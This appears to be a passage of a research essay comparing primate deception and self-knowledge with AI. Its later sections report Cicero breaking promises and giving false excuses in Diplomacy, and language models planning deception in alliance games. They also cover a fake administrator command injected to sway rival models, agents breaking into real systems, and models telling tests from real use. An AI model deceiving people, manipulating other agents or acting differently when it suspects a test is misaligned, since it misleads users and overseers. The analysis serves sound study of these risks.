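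Jane Goodall reported a chimpanzee that spotted fruit in a tree and avoided even looking at it until the others had left. De Waal saw chimpanzees cover their fear grimaces with a hand, presumably to hide them from rivals. A chimpanzee cannot see its own grimace, so hiding it suggests that the animal links the feeling of its face to what others can see there. This link comes closer to self-knowledge than anything in the food contests, if de Waal interpreted the gesture correctly.

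Critics rightly call such records anecdotes. Observers write down the striking cases and forget the times a juvenile screamed and nothing came of it, so no one can tell from the records whether a trick works more often than expected by chance. No one can rerun the event with the dominant looking the other way, either. Collecting many reports from independent observers makes it less likely that any one pattern is a fluke, but does not remove the bias towards memorable successes. The records are most useful as a source of cases to test.

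### Hiding an approach, a hand and a noise

*Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006) reports an experiment in which chimpanzees competed with a person who could pull food out of their reach. From their first trials, eight chimpanzees preferred to approach the food by a route that the person could not see, and sometimes took a detour to do so. In the earlier food contests, the barrier was already in place and the subordinate only had to choose what to take. Here the chimpanzee had to keep itself out of sight, so it needed to represent both the competitor's view and the path its own body would take through that view.

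In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others* (Melis, Call and Tomasello, 2006), a person sat in a booth with a piece of food on either side. Chimpanzees could approach unseen, but had to reach for the food through a tunnel. When one tunnel was clear and the other opaque, they preferred the opaque one. In a second experiment, both tunnels were clear and the person was looking away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when it opened. The chimpanzees preferred the silent one.

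An animal that chooses the opaque tunnel treats its own arm as something others can see. In the noise test, the chimpanzee must predict a sound it has not yet made and avoid it. A plain dislike of loud noises would also lead it to the silent tunnel, so the result is convincing only if the preference weakens when there is nobody to hide from. Even if the chimpanzee is hiding, it tracks only its body and the effects of its actions, and need not think of itself as a deceiver.

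### Misleading a dominant with a glance

Looking away is a subtler way to hide information. Chimpanzees follow the gaze of others, even around barriers, so one that stares at hidden food may reveal where it is. In the 1970s Emil Menzel showed a young female, Belle, where he had hidden food and then released her with her group. A stronger male, Rock, kept taking the food from her, and she began to stay away from it while he was near.

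Katie Hall, de Waal and colleagues used a similar arrangement in a 2017 study of gaze, in which a subordinate chimpanzee knew where the food was and the dominant did not. They concluded that the subordinate used its gaze both to conceal and to reveal the food's location. To do that deliberately, it would have to know that the dominant treats the subordinate's gaze as a clue, and control where it looked despite wanting the food. But hiding the food's location could also be a habit, if the subordinate had often lost meals after looking the wrong way. The study had only one pair of chimpanzees, so it cannot show how common the skill is.

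### Quiet matings among geladas

Geladas, grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, provide better evidence from the wild because observers could compare many matings. A leader male lives with several females and tries to keep other males from mating with them. Geladas often call loudly when they mate. In 2013 Aliza le Roux and colleagues reported that a female and another male mating in secret were less likely to call than a female and her leader, and that secret matings tended to happen when the leader was further away. Leaders who found out sometimes attacked the animals involved.

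The comparison includes ordinary matings as well as concealed ones, so it avoids the usual complaint about anecdotes. Simpler explanations are still possible. A frightened animal may call less, and a male that has learned to expect an attack may be frightened whenever he mates with another male's female. To hide deliberately, the pair would have to represent how far away the leader was and whether he could hear them. They would also have to know two things about themselves, that they were making a noise and which of them was breaking whose monopoly, and be able to suppress the noise. A gelada can learn the second from having been chased. Neither partner would need to know that the leader could form a false belief about them.

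## What apes know about themselves

Unlike the baboons at Tsaobis, some chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors. So the premise that primates know little about themselves is most doubtful for the great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans).

### How many chimpanzees recognise themselves

*Simian Selves* describes Gallup's 1970 mark test, in which researchers marked four chimpanzees with odourless red dye above one eyebrow and behind one ear. The chimpanzees investigated the marks at the mirror, but macaques of three species did not. Gallup called this the first experimental demonstration of a "self-concept" in a nonhuman animal. He later found no sign of self-recognition in chimpanzees that had grown up in isolation, so the ability seems to depend on early social life.

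Four animals can show that some chimpanzees recognise themselves, but not how many do. In 1993 Povinelli and colleagues reported that 30 of 92 chimpanzees showed at least some self-directed behaviour at a mirror. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* (Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues, 2025) puts the share that show signs of self-recognition at about 80 per cent between the ages of 8 and 16 and at 35 per cent among older animals. Boredom with mirrors does not explain the decline, because the adults in Povinelli's study looked into them for as long as the younger animals did. Older chimpanzees may care less about their appearance, or may have lost the ability to recognise themselves. In another group only one of 11 chimpanzees passed the mark test, and the wild chimpanzees with a large mirror showed no self-recognition.

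If only about 35 per cent of adult chimpanzees pass the mirror test, most live among shifting coalitions without giving any sign that they recognise themselves. That doesn't prove they can't, since an animal may fail the test for lack of interest. A better check would be to give the same chimpanzees both a mirror test and a playback test like the one at Budongo. If those that ignored their reflections still reacted more strongly to a bark from their opponent's friend, some chimpanzees would know about alliances without showing that they recognise themselves. Differences between monkey and ape brains could not explain such a result within a single species.

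### Gorillas, mirrors and a box with a lid

Gorillas are more closely related to humans and chimpanzees than orangutans are, yet orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors and most gorillas appear not to. Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, scored 21 studies on the quality of their methods and on their results. Eight of the 15 studies that used a mark test reported that a gorilla responded to the mark. Methods improved over the years, but studies with better methods were no more likely to find self-recognition (correlation −0.13). Murray and colleagues conclude that differences in method do not explain the mixed results, and suggest that gorillas in general do not show compelling evidence of self-recognition.

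The evidence on both sides of that count is weaker than it looks. Five of the eight positive studies tested a single gorilla, and in three of those a keeper applied the mark. Four of the seven negative studies tested the same two gorillas. One of them, a male named Mopie, failed every time. Three years later, after other researchers had trained him to remove dots from his enclosure and his body, he used a mirror to guide his hand to a sticker. Like the macaques in Shanghai, he may have failed earlier because he lacked practice with mirrors, not awareness of his body. The fairest test was an early one by Suarez and Gallup, who marked four gorillas on the wrist as well as the face. The gorillas took an interest in the wrist marks, so they had some motivation, but they never touched the marks on their faces.

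Vanhooland and colleagues found little support for the common explanation that gorillas avoid looking one another in the eye and so never study the face in the mirror. At the zoo in Arnhem where de Waal had watched Yeroen and Luit, they gave 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas oval hand mirrors, 16 centimetres long, for two weeks, and clear plastic pieces of the same shape for a week before and a week after. The gorillas held the mirrors up to their eyes, but none gave convincing signs of recognising itself. Only two chimpanzees did, the females Erika and Tushi, who accounted for 26 of the 27 occasions on which an ape touched or groomed itself while looking at one of the objects. Erika had a small abscess on her nose and used the mirror while trying to drain it. Her case suggests that other apes may have had no reason to look, and the team did not follow up with a mark test.

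The researchers also tested whether the same apes understood that their own bodies could be in the way. In a version for human toddlers, a blanket hangs from the back of a toy shopping cart. The child has to stand on the blanket to reach the handle, and the cart will not move until the child steps off. Children begin to solve this at about the age when they recognise themselves in mirrors. For the apes, the researchers put food in a wooden box with a hinged lid, mounted on a pole so that an ape had to climb on top to reach the lid and then move off it to open it. Chimpanzees succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts and gorillas in 97 per cent. When the box hung from ropes instead, apes avoided sitting on the lid even though the ropes were less stable.

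Gorillas therefore seem to know something about their bodies that mirror tests do not reveal. How much they know is less clear, because an ape might feel the lid push against its feet and step aside, and the apes could learn from earlier versions of the task and from watching each other. Performance on the two tasks was unrelated (r = 0.12), but only two apes recognised themselves and nearly all opened the box, so the study was unlikely to detect a connection.

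### What a pass shows

Gallup defines self-recognition as "being able to be the object of your own attention". According to Kohda and colleagues, he proposed that an animal that passes the mark test has a sense of itself as continuing through time, and so can think about its past and future. They say he also proposed that it has a sense of agency, which lets it attribute knowledge and intentions to others, and a sense of its own identity, which lets it reflect on death. If he were right, the mark test would measure something close to reflective self-knowledge, and the chimpanzees that pass would refute the premise that primates have little of it.

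On Mitchell's account, an animal passes the mark test by matching the body it feels with the body it sees, which requires no thought about death or other minds. Morin distinguishes public self-awareness, which covers visible things such as appearance and behaviour, from private self-awareness, which covers emotions, goals and values. On his view, matching movements demonstrates only the public kind. De Waal rejects the idea of a single threshold for self-awareness. Some animals that fail the mark test can still use a mirror to find food, or treat their reflection as something odder than a stranger. He places these animals between those that see only another individual in the mirror and those that see themselves.

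Reports that cleaner wrasse pass the mirror test make Gallup's position harder to defend. If passing shows that an animal can reflect on its own death, then a small reef fish can too, which hardly anyone believes. Either the fish did not really pass, or the test shows less than Gallup thinks. Gallup maintains that, apart from humans, only chimpanzees and orangutans have shown clear and repeatable self-recognition.

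Kohda and colleagues showed fish photographs, some of which combined one fish's head with another's body, and only the face determined whether the viewing fish attacked. Fish scraped their own throats after seeing photographs of themselves with a brown mark painted on the throat, but not after seeing a marked stranger. Kohda and colleagues infer that the fish have a mental image of their own faces, and count this as private self-awareness. But they argue that such an image is a fairly basic ability, and that it does not imply mental time travel, an understanding of other minds or a concept of death.

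Chimpanzees that pass the mirror test probably learn what they look like, perhaps by matching movements first, since chimpanzees also recognise themselves in photographs and video recordings. But an animal that knows its own face might still have no idea what it wants or why. Gallup's claims beyond self-recognition need separate evidence, and the evidence on whether apes know their own minds comes from experiments without mirrors.

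### Declining a test

Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus macaques is the classic example of an opt-out design. A monkey sees a picture, waits, and then has to pick that picture from several. It can also decline the test and take a smaller, guaranteed reward. If it can tell whether it remembers the picture, it should decline when its memory is poor. The monkeys did this, and did well on the tests they took. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that macaques in later studies also declined more often after longer delays, or when they had seen no picture.

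If the option to decline appears alongside the test pictures, a monkey might take it only because no picture attracts it strongly, which researchers call response competition. Hampton avoided this problem by making his monkeys decide before the test appeared. A monkey might also learn from outside cues which trials are hard. But in one experiment, researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, and it still used the option properly, although nothing on the screen distinguished those trials.

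When researchers temporarily deactivated parts of the frontal cortex in macaques, the monkeys became worse at judging their own memories but remembered just as much. Like people, macaques can also be overconfident because of cues that don't affect their accuracy. In a matching task, the contrast of the images changed how confident the monkeys were but not how often they were right.

Researchers have rarely used the standard opt-out test with apes, because it takes many hundreds of trials to learn. In a simpler version, the experimenter hides two grapes under one of several cups and puts one grape under another cup as a safe choice. Orangutans and gorillas tended to choose the single grape when they had not seen where the two went. But when they had to choose before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment used the safe option in the right trials. Chimpanzees did better on a computerised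 task in which a correct answer earned a reward that was available only briefly, at a dispenser some metres away. They left for the dispenser before learning whether their answer was correct, and did so more often when it was.

### Looking before choosing

In a 2001 experiment, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter gave apes a more natural way to deal with ignorance. An experimenter hid food in one of several tubes, either in full view of the ape or behind a screen. Chimpanzees and orangutans usually chose the right tube straight away when they had seen the food go in, and were more likely to bend down and look through the tubes first when they had not.

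An ape could search for food by following the rule "if you see food, reach for it, and if you don't, search until you do", without monitoring its own knowledge. Call's later experiments make this rule less plausible. Apes searched less if they had heard the food rattle when the experimenter shook the tube containing it. They also checked more often when the reward was better, even when they had already seen where it was. Call compared them to travellers who keep checking for their passports. When looking took more effort, apes gave up the unnecessary looks but kept most of the necessary ones.

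Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018), in *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information*, tested information-seeking in three chimpanzees in another way. Food lay in one of five covered containers, and a chimpanzee could either point to one at once or take a plastic pipe, lift the lids with it, and hand it back before choosing. When the experimenters handed over the pipe on every trial, each chimpanzee used it about 20 times to recheck a container where it had just seen food. Once they had to give up an immediate choice to get the pipe, they gradually learned to take it mainly when they had seen only an empty container. They then chose correctly on 65 of the 67 trials in which they used it.

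In the last experiment, the containers held foods of different value. A chimpanzee following the search rule should have pointed as soon as it knew where any food was. Instead, all three took the pipe when they knew where the poorer food was but not the better one. A more elaborate rule, such as "search until you have seen the best food", would fit these results. However, an animal following it would have to keep track of whether it had seen the best food, which is itself a modest form of metacognition.

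Subias and colleagues conclude that researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, while the results for capuchins remain unclear. They add that response competition could still explain most of the tube experiments with apes. Apes also use inference less than one might expect. After finding all but one tube empty, they rarely choose the last without looking, especially when there are many tubes.

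Even a firm result would leave open what kind of self-knowledge the animal had. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and his colleagues argue that animals may react to feelings such as anxiety or curiosity without realising that they lack knowledge. On this view, a monkey declines a hard test because the test makes it feel bad. The distinction matters a great deal for reflective self-knowledge, which requires an animal to think of the ignorance as its own, but it hardly matters for power-seeking, since a subordinate that hesitates when it is unsure who is watching gains the same advantage either way.

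The monkey results also contradict Seyfarth and Cheney's claim that monkeys do not know what they know. Rhesus macaques fail the ordinary mark test but have passed several kinds of metacognition test. Guinea baboons sought more information when they needed it, though researchers have tested the baboons with only one method. Metacognition therefore does not appear to depend on recognising oneself in a mirror.

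### Using one's own eyes to judge a rival's

In Heyes's test of whether an animal understands what others see, the animal would try on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look alike from the outside except for the colour of their rims. The wearer can see through one pair but not the other. The animal would then beg for food from two people, each wearing one pair. Since it has never watched anyone else use the goggles, it would have to use its own experience of wearing them to tell which person can see.

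In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) replaced the goggles with masks. They let 25 chimpanzees try looking through a mask that was either opaque or made of see-through fly screen that looked solid from outside. An experimenter then held a mask to her face and turned towards one of two objects. Whichever mask they had tried, the chimpanzees looked at the object she faced in about 60 per cent of trials. In a similar test with blindfolds, 18-month-old human infants followed the adult's gaze less when they had found the blindfold opaque. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow a turned head automatically because they lose little by doing so.

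In a second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while a person sat opposite, but she pulled the food away if she saw a hand. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of fly screen. With the lids open, the chimpanzees found that they could see through the screen. With the lids closed, both looked solid from the chimpanzees' side, but the person could still see through the screen. To choose the box where she could not see its hand, a chimpanzee had to remember that it had seen through the screen itself.

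The chimpanzees preferred the opaque box, and had no preference when the person had left the room. They did not improve with practice, so they probably did not learn the answer from their rewards. But they chose the opaque box in only about 56 per cent of the 24 trials, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent, so the difficulty may lie in stealing while being watched rather than in remembering the screen. Karg and colleagues also acknowledge another explanation. A chimpanzee might learn, still from its own looking, that the screen can be seen through, as it might learn that a branch can be climbed, and then avoid food in the rival's line of sight.

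*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) used a false-belief film to test whether apes draw on their own experience to predict what someone else will do. The study tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans (Smithsonian magazine, *Great Apes May Use Their Own Experience*). One group had found that a barrier was see-through at close range, and the other that it was opaque. Both then watched the same film, in which an actor went behind such a barrier while an object moved. If apes use their own experience, only those that had found the barrier opaque should expect him to search in the wrong place, and the apes' eye movements fitted that prediction. Both groups had seen the actor behave identically, so they could not have predicted his search from his behaviour alone (Kyoto University, *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience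 to anticipate others' actions*, 2019).

This is stronger evidence than the box experiment against the idea that apes rely on rules about a rival's behaviour, though it measures only where apes look. The ability may not be common among animals that are good at following people, as *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result in dogs. For apes, at least, self-knowledge can be useful in competition, because an ape can use what it has seen through a barrier to work out what a rival can see.

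### Did apes learn about others by monitoring themselves?

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) proposes how these linked abilities evolved. Many mammals monitor their own behaviour, for example by holding back an impulse. Tomasello argues that great apes evolved a second tier that monitors decision-making itself, including their goals and whether they have enough information. Apes feed on fruit that grows in patches, which a dominant can monopolise, so subordinates gained by predicting their rivals. In his account, they did this by attributing to rivals the states they already monitored in themselves.

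Tomasello's theory is the most serious objection to treating knowledge of rivals and knowledge of oneself as separate abilities. If he is right, an ape works out what a dominant has seen by using its ability to monitor what it has seen itself, and an animal without that ability would be poor at judging what rivals have seen. The theory predicts that species good at one should be good at the other. Capuchins fit, since their metacognition is doubtful and they did not go for the hidden food first when they had a head start on a dominant. Rhesus macaques are harder to fit to the theory. Subias and colleagues rate their success on metacognition tests as high as chimpanzees', which suggests that the second tier is not unique to apes. Tomasello allows that other primates may share it, but comparisons are difficult because macaques usually receive long computer training and apes do not.

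His main evidence for the link within apes is the box experiment, where the preference was 56 per cent. Another study he cites had more mixed results. Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues let chimpanzees choose the larger of two rewards, then turned the boxes so that lenses made the other reward look larger. The chimpanzees looked again before their final choice, as five-year-old children did. But when a partner pointed to the other box, only the children checked again. The chimpanzees could question their own judgement when they saw a reason to, but did not treat another animal's judgement as a reason, though they may simply not have trusted the partner.

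The theory also covers less of power modelling than it seems to, because it concerns only what others see, know and want. Tomasello recalls that he and Call wrote in 1997 that many primates knew who was dominant to whom and who was friendly with whom, though the two had then found no solid evidence that any primate understood another's mental states. To recognise a rank reversal it hears, a baboon needs to know the ranks but may not need to understand mental states. So Tomasello's objection applies to a chimpanzee hiding food from a dominant, but not to the baboons' grasp of their hierarchy.

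Even if judging one's own memory and predicting rivals share an origin, one ability may no longer depend on the other. Researchers could test this by disrupting the parts of the frontal cortex that macaques use to judge their own memories and checking whether the macaques also became worse at predicting rivals. The theory also concerns only one kind of self-knowledge, metacognition. An ape could monitor its goals and perceptions closely without thinking about what kind of animal it is.

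### How an ape came to want what it wants

Apes understand something about what others want. Chimpanzees wait more patiently for a person who tries to hand over food and drops it than for one who holds it back to tease them. There is much less evidence about how they understand their own wants. The closest evidence comes from experiments about the future, such as one Perdue and colleagues describe, in which chimpanzees and orangutans passed up food they could have had at once and took a tool that would get them better food later. The apes may have expected to want the better food later, or they may simply have valued the tool.

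The mirror, memory and barrier experiments don't test whether an ape has any idea how it came to want something. A version of the goggles test could begin to do so. An ape would taste an unpromising food and find it delicious, while a stronger companion never tried it. If the ape understood that it liked the food because it had tasted it, it should expect the companion to ignore the food and see no need to hide it. If it merely found the food attractive, it should guard it from everyone. Even a clear success would show only that the ape understood the origin of one recent taste. A male chimpanzee's desire for rank comes from his evolution and upbringing, which he could not discover by comparing himself with a companion.

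## Cicero, an AI program that negotiates in the board game Diplomacy

Cicero is easier to examine than a chimpanzee because its designers published its inputs, goal and planning method. Meta (2022) announced it on 22 November 2022 as the first AI to play Diplomacy at a human level. Cicero is relevant here because it forecast which rivals would act together, although none of its inputs described it as a program.

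In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders at the same time. An attack on an equally strong defender fails, so a player usually needs another player's units to support the move. Promises of support are not binding, so an ally can change sides, as the chimpanzee Yeroen did at Arnhem.

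### How Cicero planned a turn

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes a language model joined to a separate planning program. Both drew on 125,261 games played by people on the website webDiplomacy, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages.

Cicero began by predicting what every player would do. One model estimated how likely a person would be to choose each move, given the board and the conversation so far. This model could be misled by accidental links between phrases and moves, so the planner assumed that each player balanced two aims, scoring well and playing as people usually do. In the simplest version, it gave each move a probability proportional to

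h × e^(Q/λ)

where h is the probability from the human model, Q is the share of the game's points that the player could expect after the move, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the human model. Suppose that people in England's position keep a truce 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent of the time, and that attacking would add 0.05 to England's share. With λ at 0.5, the predicted chance of an attack is 22 per cent. It rises to 40 per cent with λ at 0.05 and to 97 per cent with λ at 0.01. A friendly message raises h for the peaceful move, but a large enough gain from attacking outweighs it. Cicero never had to decide whether a message was a lie.

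Diplomacy players negotiate in private, so they know different things. To predict a player's move, Cicero used only its own conversation with that player, so it did not assume that a victim knew of a plot it had arranged with someone else. To account for deals it could not see, it sampled 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and gave more weight to those that players were likely to coordinate. These calculations served roughly the same purpose as third-party knowledge in primates.

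Next, Cicero chose the move with the highest expected score against these predictions, after adding a small term, λ times the logarithm of h, that favoured moves a person would be likely to make after the same conversation. With λ at only 0.003, this term favours the truce in the example by 0.003 × ln(80/20), or about 0.004, so Cicero in England's place would attack if that raised its expected score by more than 0.004. Bakhtin and colleagues used a higher λ to predict the other players, so Cicero was freer to depart from what the conversation suggested than it predicted its rivals would be.

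The expected scores came from a model that learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. An earlier program that had learned from self-play without human data did badly with human allies, because it didn't share their habits.

Cicero then chose the subject of its message, which the team called an intent. An intent paired the move Cicero planned to make with a move for its partner. Cicero picked the partner's move that would help Cicero most, from those that seemed reasonably likely. It recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the move from its latest plan.

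The language model wrote messages to fit the intent. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with a partner's help, for instance, the model might ask the partner for support there. To train it, the team had to label millions of old messages with the plans behind them, which is difficult when players lie. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the team gave each turn a "lie score" based on how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5 per cent of turns with the worst scores before training the model that did the labelling. The model that wrote Cicero's messages still learned from the whole collection, including the lies.

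Finally, Cicero filtered its draft messages. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move look less likely, though it caught only 65 per cent of the mismatches in a small test. A third estimated how each draft would change the recipient's move and, when the drafts differed enough in value, dropped the three out of eight that were worst for Cicero.

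### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, and its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five games.

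The team did not tell the opponents in those games that they were playing against a program. One player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but nobody acted on it. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

Cicero's negotiating was weaker than its score suggests. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them, and the researchers attribute its wins to strategy. The league results are therefore better evidence of how well Cicero predicted and planned moves than of how well it persuaded people.

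### Broken promises and a false excuse

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of its designers, said on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero also agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement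 with Russia. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

Cicero also made a false statement unrelated to strategy. After an infrastructure failure took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues call the promise to England premeditated, because Cicero had already made its plan with Germany. That order of events rules out a simple change of mind, but it does not show that Cicero devised the promise as a trick, because the planner only chose moves. The planner had even less to do with promises about later turns, since a model that imitated people supplied the intents for those turns. The filter for mismatches also let some contradictions through, and the filter for value favoured messages that would lead the recipient to do what suited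 Cicero, whether or not the messages were true. Cicero could therefore send a useful falsehood even though no part of it represented the message as false.

Park and colleagues would still call this deception, which they define as systematically producing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. They do not require the system to have beliefs or goals, just as Whiten and Byrne do not require intent in an animal. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classes Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to accept, although its designers aimed for honesty.

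Cicero also misled people by keeping quiet. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the program. When Cicero was about to attack a partner, its honest drafts would have revealed the plan, so the filter rejected all of them and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the partner's message in time. Players frequently accepted this and kept cooperating, unless Cicero had already used the excuse on them. Zijlstra gives no counts, so it is hard to say how often this worked.

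He thinks that Cicero picked up the excuse from human players, who often say such things after a silence. The mention of a girlfriend probably came from them too. People chat about their personal lives during games, so the language model invented details of one. The team knew this and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce it. Neither excuse shows that Cicero was trying to pass as human.

Zijlstra also describes a similar betrayal by Diplodocus, another Meta program, in a version of Diplomacy where players cannot talk. In one game it moved into his territory, then repeatedly used its units to support his. The support had no tactical value and looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. His memory of a single game cannot show that the friendly moves were part of a plan.

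### What Cicero represented about itself

Cicero was good at self-tracking. Its inputs identified the country it was playing and listed every power's units and supply centres, past orders, and Cicero's planned moves. Cicero used this information to estimate its expected score and update its plan after every message.

Each message in Cicero's training data came with the writer's skill rating, from 1 to 5. During play, the team always set this rating to 5 so that the language model would imitate strong players. The rating affected how Cicero wrote but was not based on Cicero's own record.

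The girlfriend excuse is weak evidence that Cicero didn't know it was a program. A model trained to write like a human player would probably give such an answer either way, and this one was also trained on internet text, which may have included facts about AI. Cicero's design is better evidence, because its planner compared moves and scores and had no input for how engineers had built or tested Cicero. Messages could affect the plan only by changing the planner's predictions of players' moves.

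Cicero's designers decided that it should maximise its share of the points and stay close to human play, and the program had no way to question either aim. It could pursue supply centres effectively without representing why it pursued them.

Cicero still falls short of Carlsmith's strategic awareness because, like AlphaGo, it modeled only a game. It modeled people only as players who might move armies and fleets. Even within the game, it reasoned about conversations only in terms of the current turn and did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later. If de Waal is right that Yeroen chose Nikkie because Nikkie would go on needing him, Yeroen looked further ahead in that respect.

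### General language models in games of alliance

Cicero needed special training on Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary language models can play the full game without it if a program describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 41.2 points on a scale that combines survival, supply centres and early victory, while the weakest models scored about 30. These scores are weak evidence of how the models would do against Cicero's opponents, who were people.

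Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o, another language model, to find promises in the messages of four models and check them against the next orders. On average, the models broke between 35.2 per cent of their promises (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 per cent (Kimi K2). The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack jointly | To support a unit |
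|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises restrict them most. Incompetence could explain some of the pattern, because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and general models often get support orders wrong. A promise to do nothing is also the easiest kind to keep by accident.

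How hard the models pushed for territory depended partly on their instructions. Mistral Small ordered 58.9 per cent of its units to stay where they were, but only 24.1 per cent after the researchers rewrote the prompt to insist that holding still never wins. With the rewritten prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten instead of three. Relations with the other powers usually worsened as a model gained supply centres, which fits the pattern at Arnhem, where the strongest male drove his rivals to band together.

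In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models play against people in a simpler game based on Risk. Four players, each with a secret objective, compete for 12 territories and make non-binding private deals. People won 41.5 per cent of 82 games, each with one person and three AI opponents. From the same starting positions, a mixed group of models averaged 22.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the human one.

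The models in this study wrote down private reasons for their moves, which the researchers could compare with the models' messages to rivals. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations. It also kept 77.7 per cent of its agreements, compared with 65.4 per cent for people, so a player can deceive often and still be a fairly reliable partner. In separate games, prompting the mixed group to deceive when necessary raised its win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent, and barring negotiation lowered it to 12.3 per cent.

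In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives clashed. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, kept accepting Blue's support, and finally attacked Blue to win. Yellow's private notes make this better evidence of planned deception than anything in Cicero's transcripts. The notes are not conclusive, because the reasons a language model gives do not always match what produced its answer, as Park and colleagues point out.

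These general models have read far more about AI than Cicero had, but neither study tested whether knowing that they were AI systems helped them to win. In the closest experiment, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, and gave it a fake administrator's command to slip into its messages. The command shifted the attitudes of the other powers, all played by Mistral Small, more than twice as far as the best ordinary form of persuasion did. The trick relied on the rivals being language models, but the experimenters had supplied it, so Turkey did not have to work out what its rivals were.

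## Language-model agents that entered real computer systems in 2026

Cicero planned its moves without any information about what it was. Newer language models can explain at length how developers build, train and test systems like them, but it is less clear whether this knowledge guides what they do. In 2026, agents built on such models (programs in which a model runs commands and acts on the results) broke into the computers of real organisations during tests. Investigators could read the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out its next step. No primate study has this kind of evidence, but it is no more conclusive than the private notes of the models that played alliance games.

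### Test scores for self-knowledge

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, contains more than 13,000 questions that test whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, tell a test from a real user's prompt, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. All 16 models in the study did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models trained as chat assistants outscored their base models, although they did no better on general knowledge. Assistant training therefore seems to teach a model something about itself.

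Later work concentrated on evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

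These scores measure how well a model classifies transcripts when asked, but the same model might never raise the possibility of a test during its own work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found this difference when it studied whether models would sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when prompted.

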